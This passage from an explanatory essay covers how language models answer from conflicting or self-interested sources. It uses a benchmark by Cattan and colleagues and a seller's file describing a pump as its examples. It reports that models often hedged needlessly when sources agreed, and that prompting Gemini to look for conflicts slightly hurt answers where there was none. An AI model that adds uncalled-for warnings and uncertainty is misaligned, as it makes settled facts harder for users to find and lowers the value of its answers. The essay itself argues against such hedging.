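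Answers improved by 9 points on average when a model first named the type of conflict, and by 24 when it was told the correct type. The models could therefore often write a suitable answer once they knew the type, but they had trouble identifying it themselves, and the best one was right 65.3% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. A language model judged the answers, though it agreed with human judgements in 89 of 100 cases.

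This scheme has no category for the seller's file. If all five documents in the file describe the pump as sound, they don't conflict, so the expected answer is direct and expresses no uncertainty. A model that followed the scheme would write, "The pump is sound." Cattan and colleagues designed their categories for ordinary search results, where agreement between nine pages often means that a fact is settled. To cover the pump, the scheme would need another category for documents that agree but all come from one interested party. The expected answer would name that party and explain how much evidence the agreement between its own documents provides.

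The misinformation category doesn't cover the seller's report either. In that category, the model is supposed to disregard a source that is probably false, but his report may well be true. Only five of the 458 questions fell into this category, which Cattan and colleagues attribute to search engines demoting misleading pages. The low count is little evidence about true but self-serving pages, because a search engine has less reason to demote them.

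### Doesn't constant attribution get in the way?

If a model wrote "according to" before every statement, readers would have trouble finding the settled facts. A model asked when the *Titanic* sailed should answer 10 April 1912 without listing the websites that agree. In the unsuitable answers that Cattan and colleagues examined, models often hedged unnecessarily, expressing uncertainty or offering several possibilities when the sources agreed or one was out of date. Telling Gemini to look for conflicts made it slightly worse on questions without any, though much better on contested ones.

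Warnings also stop being informative if they appear everywhere. If a model adds "the source may be biased" to 95% of its weak claims and 95% of its strong ones, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, and readers would be right to ignore it.

If independent evidence supports an interested party's claim, a model can state the claim plainly. It can also state plainly what the party has no reason to misreport, such as a seller's description of which way a machine's shaft turns. When attributing a claim, the model should mention the party's interest only if the answer depends on the party's word and the party gains from being believed. One note at the start can cover all the claims from the party's file.

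The other complaint is that attribution leaves the checking to the user. This is a fair criticism of the second answer, which names a source but doesn't help the buyer judge it. The third answer does as much of the checking as a model can do from the file. Someone still has to test the pump, but the buyer would have needed to arrange that even if the model had confidently called the pump sound.

Naming a test is also fairer to honest sellers than only giving a warning. A warning gives the buyer a reason to avoid every seller, including those with good pumps. A sound pump has a 95% chance of passing the test, and a pass gives the buyer evidence that the seller's own report could not.
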